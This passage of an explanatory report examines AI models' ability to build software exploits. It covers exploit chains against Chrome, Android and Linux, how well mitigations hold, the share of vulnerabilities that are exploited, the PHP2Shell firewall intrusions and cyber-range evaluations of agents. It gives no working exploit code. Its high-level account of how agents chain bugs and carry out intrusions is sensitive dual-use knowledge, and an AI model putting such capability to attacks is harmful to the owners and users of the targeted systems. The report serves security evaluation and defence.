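Two weeks later came Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026), which describes five attacks that an unreleased research model had helped to build over several months:

| Target | Result |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Ran code after one click |
| Safari | Exploit chain after one click |
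| Android | Bypassed the lock screen |
| Windows | Remote denial of service |
| Linux | Ran code remotely with no action by the user |

The Chrome attack combined four bugs to escape the sandbox, and nobody is known to have used these exploits in a real attack, according to TECH+'s *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026). In the Android test, the model extracted files from a locked Pixel 9 phone, according to Ticong's *Claude Builds Five Exploit Chains Across Major Platforms* (2026). The Windows attack only put the machine out of service.

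Some of these targets had withstood attacks in other trials that year. Epoch AI's attacks on Chrome failed, and Mythos Preview exploited none of its remote Linux kernel bugs. The Linux results may concern different parts of the system, since "Linux" often refers to both the kernel and the programs that come with it. Even so, a defense that stopped one model in 2026 did not necessarily stop another.

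### Are tedious defenses now useless?

Carlini and colleagues predicted in April 2026 that defenses which work mainly by making exploitation tedious would lose value against AI agents, while hard barriers would hold up better. Some security researchers argue that agents have already made the first kind useless, because an agent can keep improving an exploit by itself. Others argue that a defense still stops most attempts if it denies attackers an ability they need.

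The idea that mitigations mostly remove the easy cases is older than AI agents. Ablon and Bogart wrote in 2017 that exploit developers did not see sandboxes as impossible to overcome. BUSBY had five exploits for virtual machines or the software that keeps them apart. Ablon and Bogart's report advised defenders who wanted real isolation to separate systems physically.

Ordinary mitigations stopped many exploits in figures from May 2026, contrary to the claim that they are useless. With standard mitigations on, Mythos Preview lost 77% of its ExploitGym successes in userspace programs, where the only defenses were address randomization and stack canaries. It lost 55% in V8, where the heap sandbox was also on. The older, simpler defenses therefore stopped at least as large a share as the setup with a sandbox, although some of the losses in both settings were due to chance.

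In the October Linux results, by contrast, GPT-6 Cyber built root exploits for 55% of the vulnerabilities it reproduced, with kernel address randomization and other standard protections on. It was a stronger model, and it could look for bugs that suited its purpose instead of using one it was given. This helps because a suitable second bug can defeat address randomization or a sandbox.

The line between tedious and hard defenses is therefore less clear than it sounds, because many barriers are hard only while the extra bug needed to pass them is hard to find. If agents can find such bugs easily, they weaken a sandbox without overcoming any tedious defense. XBOW needed three bugs to get out of Chrome and Anthropic's model needed four, so the sandbox still made the attack harder, but it adds less difficulty as bugs become easier to find.

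MiraclePtr, a Chrome defense against use-after-free bugs, keeps freed memory out of use while a protected pointer still points to it, so an attacker cannot fill that memory with new data. Since Chrome 128, Google has not treated the bugs MiraclePtr covers as security issues. When researchers reproduce a use-after-free in an AddressSanitizer build of Chrome, the output shows whether MiraclePtr protects against it. If it does, Google handles the report as an ordinary bug and pays no reward, although a sanitizer-based score would still count the crash.

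In spring 2026, when Google cut its payments for ordinary crash reports, it was offering a $250,000 bonus for bypassing the MiraclePtr defense, according to SecurityWeek. This is some evidence that Google considers MiraclePtr difficult to bypass, though a company can safely offer a large prize if it doesn't expect to pay it often.

Memory tagging should also do more than add tedious work, because the processor blocks memory access through a pointer whose label doesn't match. But an attacker who learns or guesses the right label can get past the check, so tagging, like address randomization, depends partly on a secret. Tagging may matter as much for making exploits less reliable as for preventing them. A wrong guess can crash the program, so an exploit that depends on guessing will sometimes fail where the defender can see it.

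Google cut its basic reward for a memory error to $500, but it kept its full-chain award for Chrome at $250,000 and raised the top award for its Pixel security chip from $1 million to $1.5 million. If agents had already made exploits cheap, the prices of the most difficult ones should have fallen. Bounties respond slowly and reflect what a vendor wants, though, so private prices could still have fallen.

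Neither XBOW nor Anthropic's five attacks shows how often defenses hold, because a list of successes omits the bugs and exploits that did not lead to a successful attack. A mitigation that stops nearly every attempt can still fail against an attacker who can keep trying. The ExploitGym losses are therefore better evidence about a typical crash, while the Chrome chains better show what a determined, well-equipped team can do.

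## How often known vulnerabilities have been exploited

Most published vulnerabilities are not known to have been used in an attack. Estimates of the exploited share range from under 1% to about 6%, largely because researchers look for attacks in different places and count different things.

The figures describe three different things: whether anyone has published exploit code for a vulnerability, whether a sensor or investigator has detected an attempt to exploit it on a real system, and whether such attempts have spread to many organizations. Vulnerabilities with published code often have no detected attacks, and attackers often exploit vulnerabilities that have no published code.

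### Published exploit code

In *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines*, Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues (2020) checked 75,807 vulnerabilities with CVE numbers against two common collections of public exploits. They found exploits for 3,164 of them over six years and estimated that 4.1% of vulnerabilities have public exploit code within a year. Half of the exploits appeared within two days, but the mean delay was 91 days because some came much later.

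*Improving vulnerability remediation through better exploit prediction* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2020) found exploit code for 9,726 of 75,976 vulnerabilities published from 2009 to 2018. That share, 12.8%, is three times as high. The researchers searched more places, including commercial exploit collections.

The share may be even higher for recent vulnerabilities. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) puts it at 19% for the 21,667 vulnerabilities the company collected in the first half of 2026. But AI has made published code a less reliable sign of danger. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploits, counted more than 14,400 exploits for 10,480 vulnerabilities numbered in 2025, and attributes much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work.

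### Detected attacks

Jacobs and colleagues found that exploitation had been detected for 4,183 (5.5%) of the same 75,976 vulnerabilities. Much of their data came from the security company Fortinet, whose devices scan customers' network traffic for known attack patterns. An earlier study had found only 1.4%, but it relied on one company's attack signatures, which covered only Microsoft products. At least part of the increase therefore came from broader detection.

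Only about half of the 4,183 exploited vulnerabilities had public exploit code. By these counts, attackers targeted roughly 22% of the vulnerabilities with public code and 3% of the others. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 1* also reports a sevenfold difference, although the overall exploitation rate in its data was only 2%.

The largest count comes from work on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), a free service that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit each published vulnerability. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) describes the original version, whose estimates covered the following year. Later versions cover the next 30 days, because organizations usually plan their patching month by month.

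For the third version, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues combined data from four sensor networks (*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, 2023). Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 of the 192,035 vulnerabilities published by the end of that period, or 6.4%. The data don't show which attempts succeeded, or distinguish researchers' probes from criminals' attacks. Jacobs and colleagues doubt that probes make up much of the total.

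Empirical Security (2026), whose team helped create EPSS, has since put the share of vulnerabilities "ever exploited" at only about one in 40, but this may be the share exploited in a single month. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that a random guess would score about 0.025, or one in 40, on the company's test of the system. On the usual test of this kind, that score equals the share of vulnerabilities exploited during the test window, which for EPSS would be 30 days. The earlier sensor data also suggest a monthly figure, since they show attacks on almost 8,000 vulnerabilities in December 2022 alone, about one in 40 of the 318,000 that EPSS now covers.

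CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a much shorter list called Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) and sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix each vulnerability on it. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* counted 1,814 entries in early December 2026, about 0.6% of all published vulnerabilities. In December 2022, the list included only 5.9% of the vulnerabilities that the EPSS sensors detected attackers targeting that month.

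Counts for the first half of 2026 also differ. The monthly figures in 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* add up to 146 new entries on the US list from January to June. Flashpoint tracked 239 vulnerabilities under attack, and VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 with newly found evidence of exploitation. VulnCheck's decoys, which are real vulnerable machines, recorded attacks on 61 of the 495, and only 12 of those 61 were on the US list.

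### Widespread attacks

Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* finds that under 5% of exploited vulnerabilities are used in attacks on more than a tenth of organizations worldwide. It also finds that about 6% of all published vulnerabilities have been exploited, so fewer than three in every 1,000 published vulnerabilities are used that widely.

| Event | Vulnerabilities and period | Source of the data | Share |
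|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit code published | 75,807, over six years | Two public collections (Householder and colleagues) | 4.2% |
| Exploit code published | 75,976, from 2009–2018 | Public and commercial collections (Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) | 12.8% |
| Attack detected | 75,976, from 2009–2018 | Fortinet and other security groups (Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) | 5.5% |
| Attack detected | 192,035, attacks from mid-2016 to 2022 | Four sensor networks (Jacobs and colleagues, 2023) | 6.4% |
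| On the US list | About 318,000, entries to December 2026 | CISA (0dayNews) | 0.6% |
| Attacks on over 10% of organizations | All published vulnerabilities | Cyentia Institute | Under 0.3% |

### Microsoft's own flaws

Microsoft has published figures on exploitation over a long enough period to show a trend. In *Windows 10 Mitigation Improvements*, Weston (2016) counted the patched flaws that let an attacker run code or gain privileges, and how many of them attackers had exploited within 30 days of the patch.

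| Year of patch | Flaws patched | Exploited within 30 days | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 121 | 24 | 20% |
| 2010 | 218 | 61 | 28% |
| 2013 | 287 | 21 | 7% |
| 2015 | 414 | 18 | 4% |

The share fell partly because Microsoft was patching more flaws, but the number exploited also fell by 70% between 2010 and 2015. Weston credits the company's investment in mitigations. Microsoft gave the same explanation for a 70% fall in exploited code-execution flaws between 2010 and 2013, naming address randomization among the causes. This explanation is plausible, but the company was judging its own work, and some attackers may have moved to other companies' software.

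In a 2019 talk, Microsoft's Matt Miller said that 90% of the zero-days exploited in Microsoft products in 2018 were used in targeted attacks, according to MacSurfer's *Microsoft: Improved security features are delaying hackers from attacking Windows users*. He added that it had become uncommon for an exploit to appear within 30 days of a patch unless the flaw was already a zero-day.

More recent shares are lower still, but they cover all kinds of flaw, whereas Microsoft's older figures covered only two of the most dangerous kinds. Tenable's *Microsoft Patch Tuesday 2025 Year in Review* (2025) counts 1,130 flaws patched that year, including 24 (2.1%) that attackers had exploited as zero-days. STAR Labs' running tally, *Microsoft Patch Tuesday, tracked*, lists 147 exploited flaws among 8,106 (1.8%) over 91 months. For the first half of 2026, it lists 13 among 844 (1.5%).

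### The share that are memory errors

Google's threat-intelligence group tracked 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but below the record of 100 in 2023. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) classifies roughly 35% of the 90 as memory-safety errors, mainly use-after-free bugs and out-of-bounds writes.

By contrast, memory errors made up around 70% of the flaws Microsoft patched over 12 years, according to PortSwigger's *Exploit mitigation can only go so far*. Microsoft's figures cover one company that writes a lot of C and C++, while Google's also cover web software and network equipment, where other mistakes are common. Attackers still exploit memory errors, particularly uses after free, which remain a leading way into browsers and operating-system kernels.

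Other flaws can be easier to exploit. Injection flaws, in which a program treats an attacker's text as a command, often let attackers run code reliably "without the complexity of memory corruption exploits", according to Charrier and colleagues. These flaws were common in business software and appliances, which accounted for 43 of the 90 zero-days. Missing or faulty login checks were also common. Memory sanitizers miss most flaws of both kinds, so a sanitizer-based score measures skill with roughly a third of the zero-days in Google's count.

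That fraction describes vulnerabilities, not attacks. Three memory errors combined to break into one phone count as three, while a single injection flaw used against hundreds of companies counts as one. Charrier and colleagues say that long chains of vulnerabilities raised the 2025 total for mobile devices.

Browsers accounted for under 10% of the zero-days, a much smaller share than in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues take this as a sign that browser defenses are working, but they also think attackers have become better at hiding. If attackers are hiding better, the count misses some of the memory-error exploits that are hardest to build.

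### From disclosure to attack

Some attacks begin before a vulnerability has a CVE number, and others begin years later. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the delay between a vulnerability's publication and the earliest evidence of exploitation. The table groups vulnerabilities by this delay, and the percentages are shares of exploited vulnerabilities only.

| Delay after publication | 2025 (884) | First half of 2026 (495) |
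|---|---|---|
| On or before the day, or still unpublished | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1–31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32–365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1–2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| More than 2 years | 25.8% | 18.6% |

The median fell from 120 days to 80, mainly because the vulnerabilities newly found to be exploited included fewer old ones and more that were between one month and one year old. The share exploited within 31 days rose only from 38.0% to 38.6%, though Garrity describes the fall in the median as faster exploitation.

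That can happen even if attackers work no faster. In the first half of 2026, 45% more vulnerabilities were published than in the previous six months, so attackers had many more new ones to choose from. The share exploited by the day of publication also shows no steady trend. *State of Exploitation 2026* (Garrity, 2026) put it at 23.6% for 2024, so it rose in 2025 and fell back in the first half of 2026.

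Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports a clearer acceleration. It counted 146 exploited vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in 2025, up from 71 in 2024, and says the time between publication and confirmed exploitation keeps shrinking. It studied a smaller group of more serious vulnerabilities, and attackers may well have sped up most on the ones most useful to them.

Attackers often exploited vulnerabilities quickly even before AI could write exploits. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* examined 473 exploited vulnerabilities from 2019 and found that attackers first exploited 44% of them within 30 days of the patch. This measure counts from the patch rather than the CVE's publication, so it isn't directly comparable to VulnCheck's.

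### Bugs that fuzzers find

No one seems to have published a count of how many of the 13,000 or more vulnerabilities found through OSS-Fuzz have been exploited by attackers. Such a count would be hard to make because the lists of exploited flaws are organized by CVE number, and many bugs that OSS-Fuzz reports never receive one. The service also tests new code continuously and reports bugs privately, so developers can fix many of them before the faulty code reaches many users.

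Before the SyzBridge study, only about 0.1% of the thousands of bugs that syzbot had found by fuzzing the Linux kernel had public exploits. But attackers used one of syzbot's bugs against Android phones, so the low rate doesn't rule out serious harm from a single bug.

Attackers have also used memory errors that fuzzers missed. In September 2023, Google patched a heap overflow (CVE-2023-4863) in libwebp, the library that Chrome and many other programs use to display WebP images, and said that an exploit was already in use. OSS-Fuzz had tested libwebp for years without finding the bug. Libwebp set aside enough memory for the tables that any valid image could need. Only an unusual invalid combination of values made the tables too large for that memory, and random changes to an image are unlikely to produce that combination.

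The libwebp case points to a bias in any comparison of fuzzer-found bugs with those used in attacks. Once developers have fixed the bugs their fuzzers can find, an attacker who wants a zero-day in the same code has to look for what is left. The bugs used in real attacks are therefore partly selected for having been missed by fuzzers, and the exploitation rate of fuzzer-found bugs is weak evidence about the bugs that remain.

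The closest published rate comes from Garrity, who checked 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI against VulnCheck's records and found confirmed exploitation of 14, or 1.3%. In the same half-year, the ratio of newly exploited to newly published vulnerabilities was 1.4%, so Garrity sees no sign that attackers are especially likely to exploit vulnerabilities found with AI.

The comparison is rough because the 495 newly exploited vulnerabilities used to calculate the 1.4% include many from earlier years. The AI-found vulnerabilities are mostly recent, so attackers have had less time to use them. With only 14 cases, the true rate could also be anywhere from about 0.8% to 2.2%. Some of the 14 were in web software such as the Ghost publishing platform, so the group is not a sample of memory errors.

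An exploitation rate based on published CVEs also leaves out most findings. By Garrity's count, Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its program for searching important software with AI, but only 126 had become published CVEs. Attackers had used one of those. The exploitation rate of the unpublished findings is unknown because outsiders can't look for attacks on a flaw that has no public description.

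### Few exploited, many exploitable

The number of Linux vulnerabilities that can be exploited can be very different from the number known to have been exploited. In Anthropic's test on 100 known kernel vulnerabilities, Claude Mythos Preview built working exploits for more than 20. According to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities gained seven Linux entries between January 1 and November 27, 2025, and nine in the same months of 2026. The model therefore exploited more vulnerabilities in a sample of 100 than the 16 added to the list for all of Linux in those two periods.

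Attackers had several reasons not to exploit the other vulnerabilities. Someone who already has an account on a machine needs only one kernel exploit that works there, so 20 more would add little. An old exploit may be enough, because many machines are unpatched. Cyentia Institute finds that 38% of exploitation attempts target vulnerabilities published more than ten years ago.

Attackers also have easier ways in than corrupting memory. Rapid7 (2026) reports that 62% of the vulnerabilities exploited in the second quarter of 2026 required no user action, up from 53% a year earlier. In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, a third of the newly exploited vulnerabilities were in content management systems, the software that runs many websites, and many of those were in WordPress plugins. Flaws in these plugins can let a criminal take over a website without corrupting memory.

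Defenders often miss attacks. Jacobs and colleagues warn that their sensors detect only attacks for which someone has written a signature. The sensors are also better at detecting attacks over a network than attacks on a machine the intruder already controls, which include most kernel exploits. Most routers and security appliances can't run the monitoring software that companies put on their computers, so Charrier and colleagues think their count for such devices is too low.

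The observed rate of exploitation sets only a minimum for the share of vulnerabilities that are exploitable. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 published vulnerabilities (60%) are exploitable, attackers use 5% of those, and defenders detect half of the vulnerabilities that attackers use. The records will then contain 15 exploited vulnerabilities, or 1.5% of those published. They would contain the same number if only 60 (6%) were exploitable but attackers used half of them and defenders again detected half of those.

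The same reasoning applies to a crash count. Attackers use only a few percent of vulnerabilities, which shows that they have not needed most of the exploits they could have had, but not that the rest of a model's crash inputs are harmless.

### If exploits become cheaper

Public exploit code gives a rough idea of what happens when exploits become easier to get, because anyone can copy it for free. Attackers targeted about 22% of vulnerabilities with public code, compared with 3% of those without it. This sevenfold difference probably overstates the effect of the code. People tend to write exploits for easily reached vulnerabilities in popular software, which attackers would favour anyway. Some of the code also appeared after the attacks began.

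The sensors detected no attacks on about 78% of these vulnerabilities, even though free code was available. Some of that code may only have crashed its target or worked in a single setup, so attackers would still have had to develop a working exploit. But the figure also suggests that exploit development is not the only limit on attacks. An attacker also needs victims who run the vulnerable software, a way to reach them, and enough profit or intelligence to justify the risk.

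For many vulnerabilities, attackers with an exploit would find plenty of unpatched systems. Research that Jacobs and colleagues cite found that the median company fixed only 15.5% of its open vulnerabilities each month. If that rate held, more than a third would still be open after six months. If exploits took less effort to write, attacks could therefore increase on n-days that defenders have been able to neglect because nobody bothered to write an exploit.

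In Cyentia Institute's 2019 data, attackers had the momentum over defenders for about nine of 15 months, and for 12 of 15 when exploit code appeared before the patch. An AI system that works from a fix in public source code, as GLM 5.3 did with Firefox, can produce an exploit before most users can install the update.

After 2010, mitigations made Microsoft's vulnerabilities harder to exploit, and attackers used fewer of them even though the company was patching more. If AI removes part of that added difficulty, the number exploited could rise again. It might not return to its old level, because attackers now have other methods that are even easier.

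The percentage of known vulnerabilities that are exploited could fall while attacks increase. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck's count of newly exploited vulnerabilities rose 10% from the previous six months, but published vulnerabilities rose 45%, so the ratio between them fell by about a quarter. AI that finds many bugs can lower the percentage just by increasing the number of published vulnerabilities, so the number exploited and the harm each one causes are better guides to risk.

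Garrity concluded from the first half of the year that AI's effect on exploitation had been "real but modest". The US list has grown faster since then. CISA added 245 entries in all of 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA KEV Catalog Expanded 20% in 2025, Topping 1,480 Entries* (2026), and 324 between January 1 and November 27, 2026. KBY Technologies found that most of the increase came after July. Additions through July were only 13% higher than a year earlier, but additions from August to November 27 more than doubled, from 72 to 152.

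This rise could have occurred because exploits had become easier to develop, but there are other possible causes. Attackers have more published vulnerabilities to choose from, investigators may be detecting more exploitation, and CISA may have changed how quickly it adds entries. The number of additions that CISA linked to ransomware stayed almost flat, at 28 compared with 29, so there is not yet evidence from the list that ransomware gangs are using more vulnerabilities.

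## Recorded attacks and tests of whole intrusions

The US list of exploited vulnerabilities grew quickly in late 2026, but it doesn't record how attackers built their exploits or whether AI helped. Investigators' reports on individual attacks sometimes include these details. One of the most detailed records from that autumn covers two flaws in PHP, a scripting language used by a large share of websites.

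### Two flaws in PHP

On October 21, 2026, the PHP Foundation released emergency patches for two PHP flaws nicknamed PHP2Shell. An attacker could use them to corrupt PHP's memory and run code on a web server without logging in. The Next Web reported that month that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. But a small team of PHP's maintainers had known about the bug for two years, according to *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026). AI may therefore have contributed more by getting people to treat the bug as urgent than by revealing it.

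Word of the flaws leaked before the patches were ready. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to October 17. GreyNoise, a company that runs decoy servers to watch for attacks, saw no related activity until the morning of October 21. According to its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026), the first scanner it saw included the nickname and part of a CVE number in its requests about five hours before the CVE entry became public. Whoever ran the scanner evidently knew of the leak.

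Many organizations feared that attackers with AI would write exploits faster than administrators could install the patches. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites (Irei, 2026, *PHP2Shell postmortem*), and Japanese banks went offline. The flaws caused this disruption before anyone had confirmed a successful attack.

### Many attempts, few break-ins

Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, had counted millions of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell by October 22. German, Dutch and Japanese officials said none had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026). The BSI is Germany's cybersecurity agency.

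Four days later there was still no mass exploitation. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026), based on attacks that the security company's sensors had blocked, found that no public exploit worked reliably on a default PHP setup. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, had linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws but withdrew that statement on October 25. The table shows what four observers had recorded by late October.

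| Observer | Counted until | Attempts | Confirmed successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdSec | October 25 | From 1,187 addresses | Not given |
| Delft Threat Intelligence Lab | October 26 | Over 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses | Not given |
| Adel Karimi of Perplexity | October 26 | Not given | 35 |
| GreyNoise | October 28 | 209,276 from 414 addresses | 2 |

Karimi's decoy servers used a setup deliberately favourable to the attacks, with a single PHP process, so the 35 successes prove that the exploits were real but not that they worked reliably elsewhere. GreyNoise's two successes don't give a success rate either, because many of the attempts may have reached sensors that weren't vulnerable.

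At least one team had a reliable exploit. Dan Guido, who runs the security firm Trail of Bits, described the firm's unreleased exploit as "production-grade". It worked against ordinary server configurations with address randomization on, even while the server was handling other requests. If Guido's description is right, the flaws could support a weaponized exploit, but the public attempts had not reached that standard.

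Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr noted that the whole industry had spent almost a week directing its AI budgets at PHP2Shell, yet reliable, indiscriminate exploitation still wasn't happening. No dependable exploit had become public, although many people wanted one and many had AI. This is evidence of the gap between a known memory error and a weaponized exploit, but the delay might have been shorter without AI companies' restrictions on exploit requests.

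The small number of break-ins reflects both the difficulty of the exploit and the size of the response. Administrators patched many servers and took others offline, which removed targets that attackers might otherwise have reached. The counts don't show how much each factor contributed, so it would be wrong to conclude from them that the alarm was unnecessary.

### The attacker who got in

On October 25, the Israeli security company Dream found an attacker's working files, including exploits, target lists, logs and about 40 scripts for use after a break-in. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers* (2026) describes a campaign against firewalls in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The logs recorded attacks in which the intruder gained root. Dream suspects a Chinese group because of the language, tools and AI models it found.

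The attacker had written an exploit for the PHP flaws independently of the public exploits. It leaked the location of PHP's code in memory. But it could run commands only from an account with few rights, and another Linux defense stopped that account from changing system files. The attacker therefore added an exploit for a Linux kernel flaw called Fragnesia, which was already public in May. The whole chain ran in less than 15 minutes.

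Much of the preparation went into adapting the exploit to its targets, because the memory locations it needed differed between firewall versions. The attacker prepared 11 version profiles but had fully tested the chain on a running copy for only one. ExploitBench doesn't test this kind of adaptation.

The attacker also had to choose whom to attack. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes how a search engine for internet-connected devices turned up about 19,000 firewalls, which the attacker narrowed to about 5,000 and then, by country and software version, to 240. Dream's researchers found that 24 of those (10%) had been compromised, although the company's headline gives the number as 25 servers. The other 216 may have been patched, or the exploit may have failed on them.

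On 22 of the 24 firewalls, the intruder only left web shells, small programs that would let them return later and send commands through a website. The intruder concentrated on the other two, which were connected to the US government. One of those two crashed and never came back online. A test that only checks whether an attack works once ignores this kind of failure.

Palo Alto Networks confirmed on October 28 that attackers were exploiting the PHP2Shell flaws through its products' management pages. The Hacker News' *Attackers Exploit PHP2Shell Flaws in Internet-Exposed Palo Alto Networks Management Interfaces* (2026) reports that the risk was highest where those pages were reachable from the internet. *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* (Jones, 2026) adds that the company acknowledged attacks on a small number of customers.

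*PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reports that nobody had compromised a WordPress site through the flaws by October 30, even though more than 22.6 million exposed systems were potentially vulnerable. A firewall maker ships many identical devices, so one carefully adjusted exploit can work on every device running the same version. Websites differ more in their software and settings, and an attacker would have to account for those differences.

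Most of the attacks on the firewalls took place on October 23 and 24, within three days of the patch. The PHP2Shell attacker looks very fast compared with the group in RAND's records, which needed a median of 22 days to go from a bug to a fully functioning exploit, but the attacker may have had a head start. Dream dates the first setup to October 8, four days before PHP reserved the CVE numbers. That early work may have been general preparation, or the attacker may already have known about the flaws.

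### The months after the patches

Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reported that nearly 30 million servers still hadn't been updated two weeks after the release. PHP had also needed a second round of patches. On November 23, *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw that could again let attackers run code on a server. An exploit developer who had already studied PHP2Shell would presumably need less time for the new flaw, as BUSBY's researchers did when they returned to a familiar target.

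By early December, when Irei asked whether PHP2Shell had been a real emergency or mass hysteria, the feared wave of attacks on ordinary websites was not the main development. The firewall intrusions were serious for the affected organizations. According to Dream, the attacker took account credentials, private keys and a full user list from the government-affiliated organization, and probably still had access to its internal network.

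### How investigators infer AI use

Dream calls the campaign AI-assisted, but its evidence that AI helped with the exploit is indirect. Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code was installed on the attacker's system, along with an AI-powered attack platform set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The structure, comments and consistency of the roughly 40 scripts also suggested to Dream that a model had helped write them.

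None of this shows which work the models did. Dream says it has "no direct evidence" that AI wrote the exploit or the later scripts, and that the operation did not appear to be fully autonomous. A careful programmer can also write consistent, well-commented code, and installed software may not have been used in an attack. Jones's article calls the campaign "AI-enabled", which is a stronger claim than these traces support. Dream has a commercial interest in the subject because it found the files with its own AI product, Hero, but it was fairly cautious about AI's role.

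Investigators can also miss an attacker's use of AI. They usually work from what the attacker left behind. An AI company can see what its customers asked a model to do, but it has no such record when an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private machine. If that attacker also deletes the working files, investigators may find an effective exploit and have no reason to suspect AI.

Unit 42 described another case ten days before Dream's discovery. *AI-Powered Espionage Campaign Targets Government Linux Infrastructure* (Porat and Fakterman, 2026) reports an operation that used custom malware, web shells and advanced credential theft. An intruder can use all three without a new memory-corruption exploit. For example, AI could make the custom malware easier to produce, and a crash-based score would not measure that improvement.

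These cases are weak evidence that cheaper exploits have reached attackers. The PHP2Shell campaign involved a memory error, and AI tools were present, but the link between them is a guess. Epoch AI notes that sceptics of Anthropic's warnings also pointed to the public release of GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on several cyber tests and had not led to a catastrophe. That argument is weaker because the public did not receive the same model that researchers tested. OpenAI's filters stopped most exploit attempts in the ExploitGym study, so the lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release is partly due to the filters.

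### What a cyber range tests

A cyber range is a simulated network that testers can attack safely. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, builds ranges with several machines, services and vulnerabilities arranged in a chain. AISI places an agent on the network and gives it an objective, and the agent must find and complete the whole attack path on its own.

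One range, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from finding out what is on the network to taking it over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the version of Mythos Preview released to Anthropic's partners completed the attack in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for an earlier version. The partner version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had finished, in three of ten attempts.

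If the 32 steps were independent and equally difficult, a model that finished 30% of its attempts would succeed at each step about 96.3% of the time, and one that finished 60% would succeed about 98.4% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty and an agent can often retry one, but the calculation shows how a small gain in reliability at each step can double the number of completed attacks.

*UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult range AISI had built. That range may soon be saturated, as CyberGym is. In November 2025, AISI had estimated that AI cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend as well.

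In CyberGym the target is a single program, but on a range the agent has to find the machines, decide which weaknesses to pursue, use what it learns on one machine to enter the next, and keep track of its progress over a long task. It may also have to abandon a route that looked promising but leads nowhere. A model could be excellent at triggering memory errors and still be poor at this work.

OpenAI's 15 internal ranges also combine misconfigurations with software vulnerabilities, and the agent has to make its own plan from an abstract goal. Irregular, the outside firm that also tested Astra, has a similar test called CyScenarioBench. Mythos 5 completed 36.7% of its runs, Mythos Preview 29.2% and Claude Opus 4.8 16.6%. Meta's Muse Spark and Google's Gemini 3 Pro completed none. These scores leave much more room for improvement than CyberGym scores did at about the same time.

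XBOW's tests of Mythos Preview help explain why a score based on source code can miss such differences. The company found that access to a running system often mattered more than access to the code, because many vulnerabilities arise from settings, other software the program relies on, or interactions between parts that are secure on their own. Even when the bug was entirely in the code, the model did worse without the running system than without the code. XBOW rated the model's judgement about which commands were safe to run as mediocre. An intruder with that weakness might break something and alert the victim.

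### What ranges leave out

A range can still make an intrusion look easier than it is. Its designers have planted at least one route to the goal, so an agent that keeps searching can find one, while a real attacker doesn't know whether a network contains a usable route. The agent also starts on the network, so the test may leave out the first break-in, which the PHP exploit provided in the firewall campaign.

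Many such tests have no active defenders. In a company, someone may notice odd logins, shut down an account or disconnect a machine halfway through the attack. In spring 2026, after Mythos Preview had completed both of AISI's earlier ranges, AISI was building harder evaluations with active defenses. Completing a range without defenders shows that a model can carry out an attack, but not whether it can do so unnoticed.

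Scores based on repeated attempts need careful interpretation for the same reason. OpenAI gives a model 16 attempts at each of its ranges and counts the range as passed if any attempt succeeds. That rule fits a criminal with many possible victims better than a spy with a single target.

Ranges can also understate what attackers could do. An agent on a range works alone, but an experienced intruder could give an agent the tedious work, correct its mistakes and supply stolen passwords or information about the victim. Dream's attacker chose targets by country and then concentrated on government systems, whereas a range's designers choose the targets in advance.

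### Intrusions without a memory error

Many intruders log in with a stolen password, use an old flaw that the victim hasn't patched, or find a service that its owner left open by mistake, so they never need to corrupt memory.

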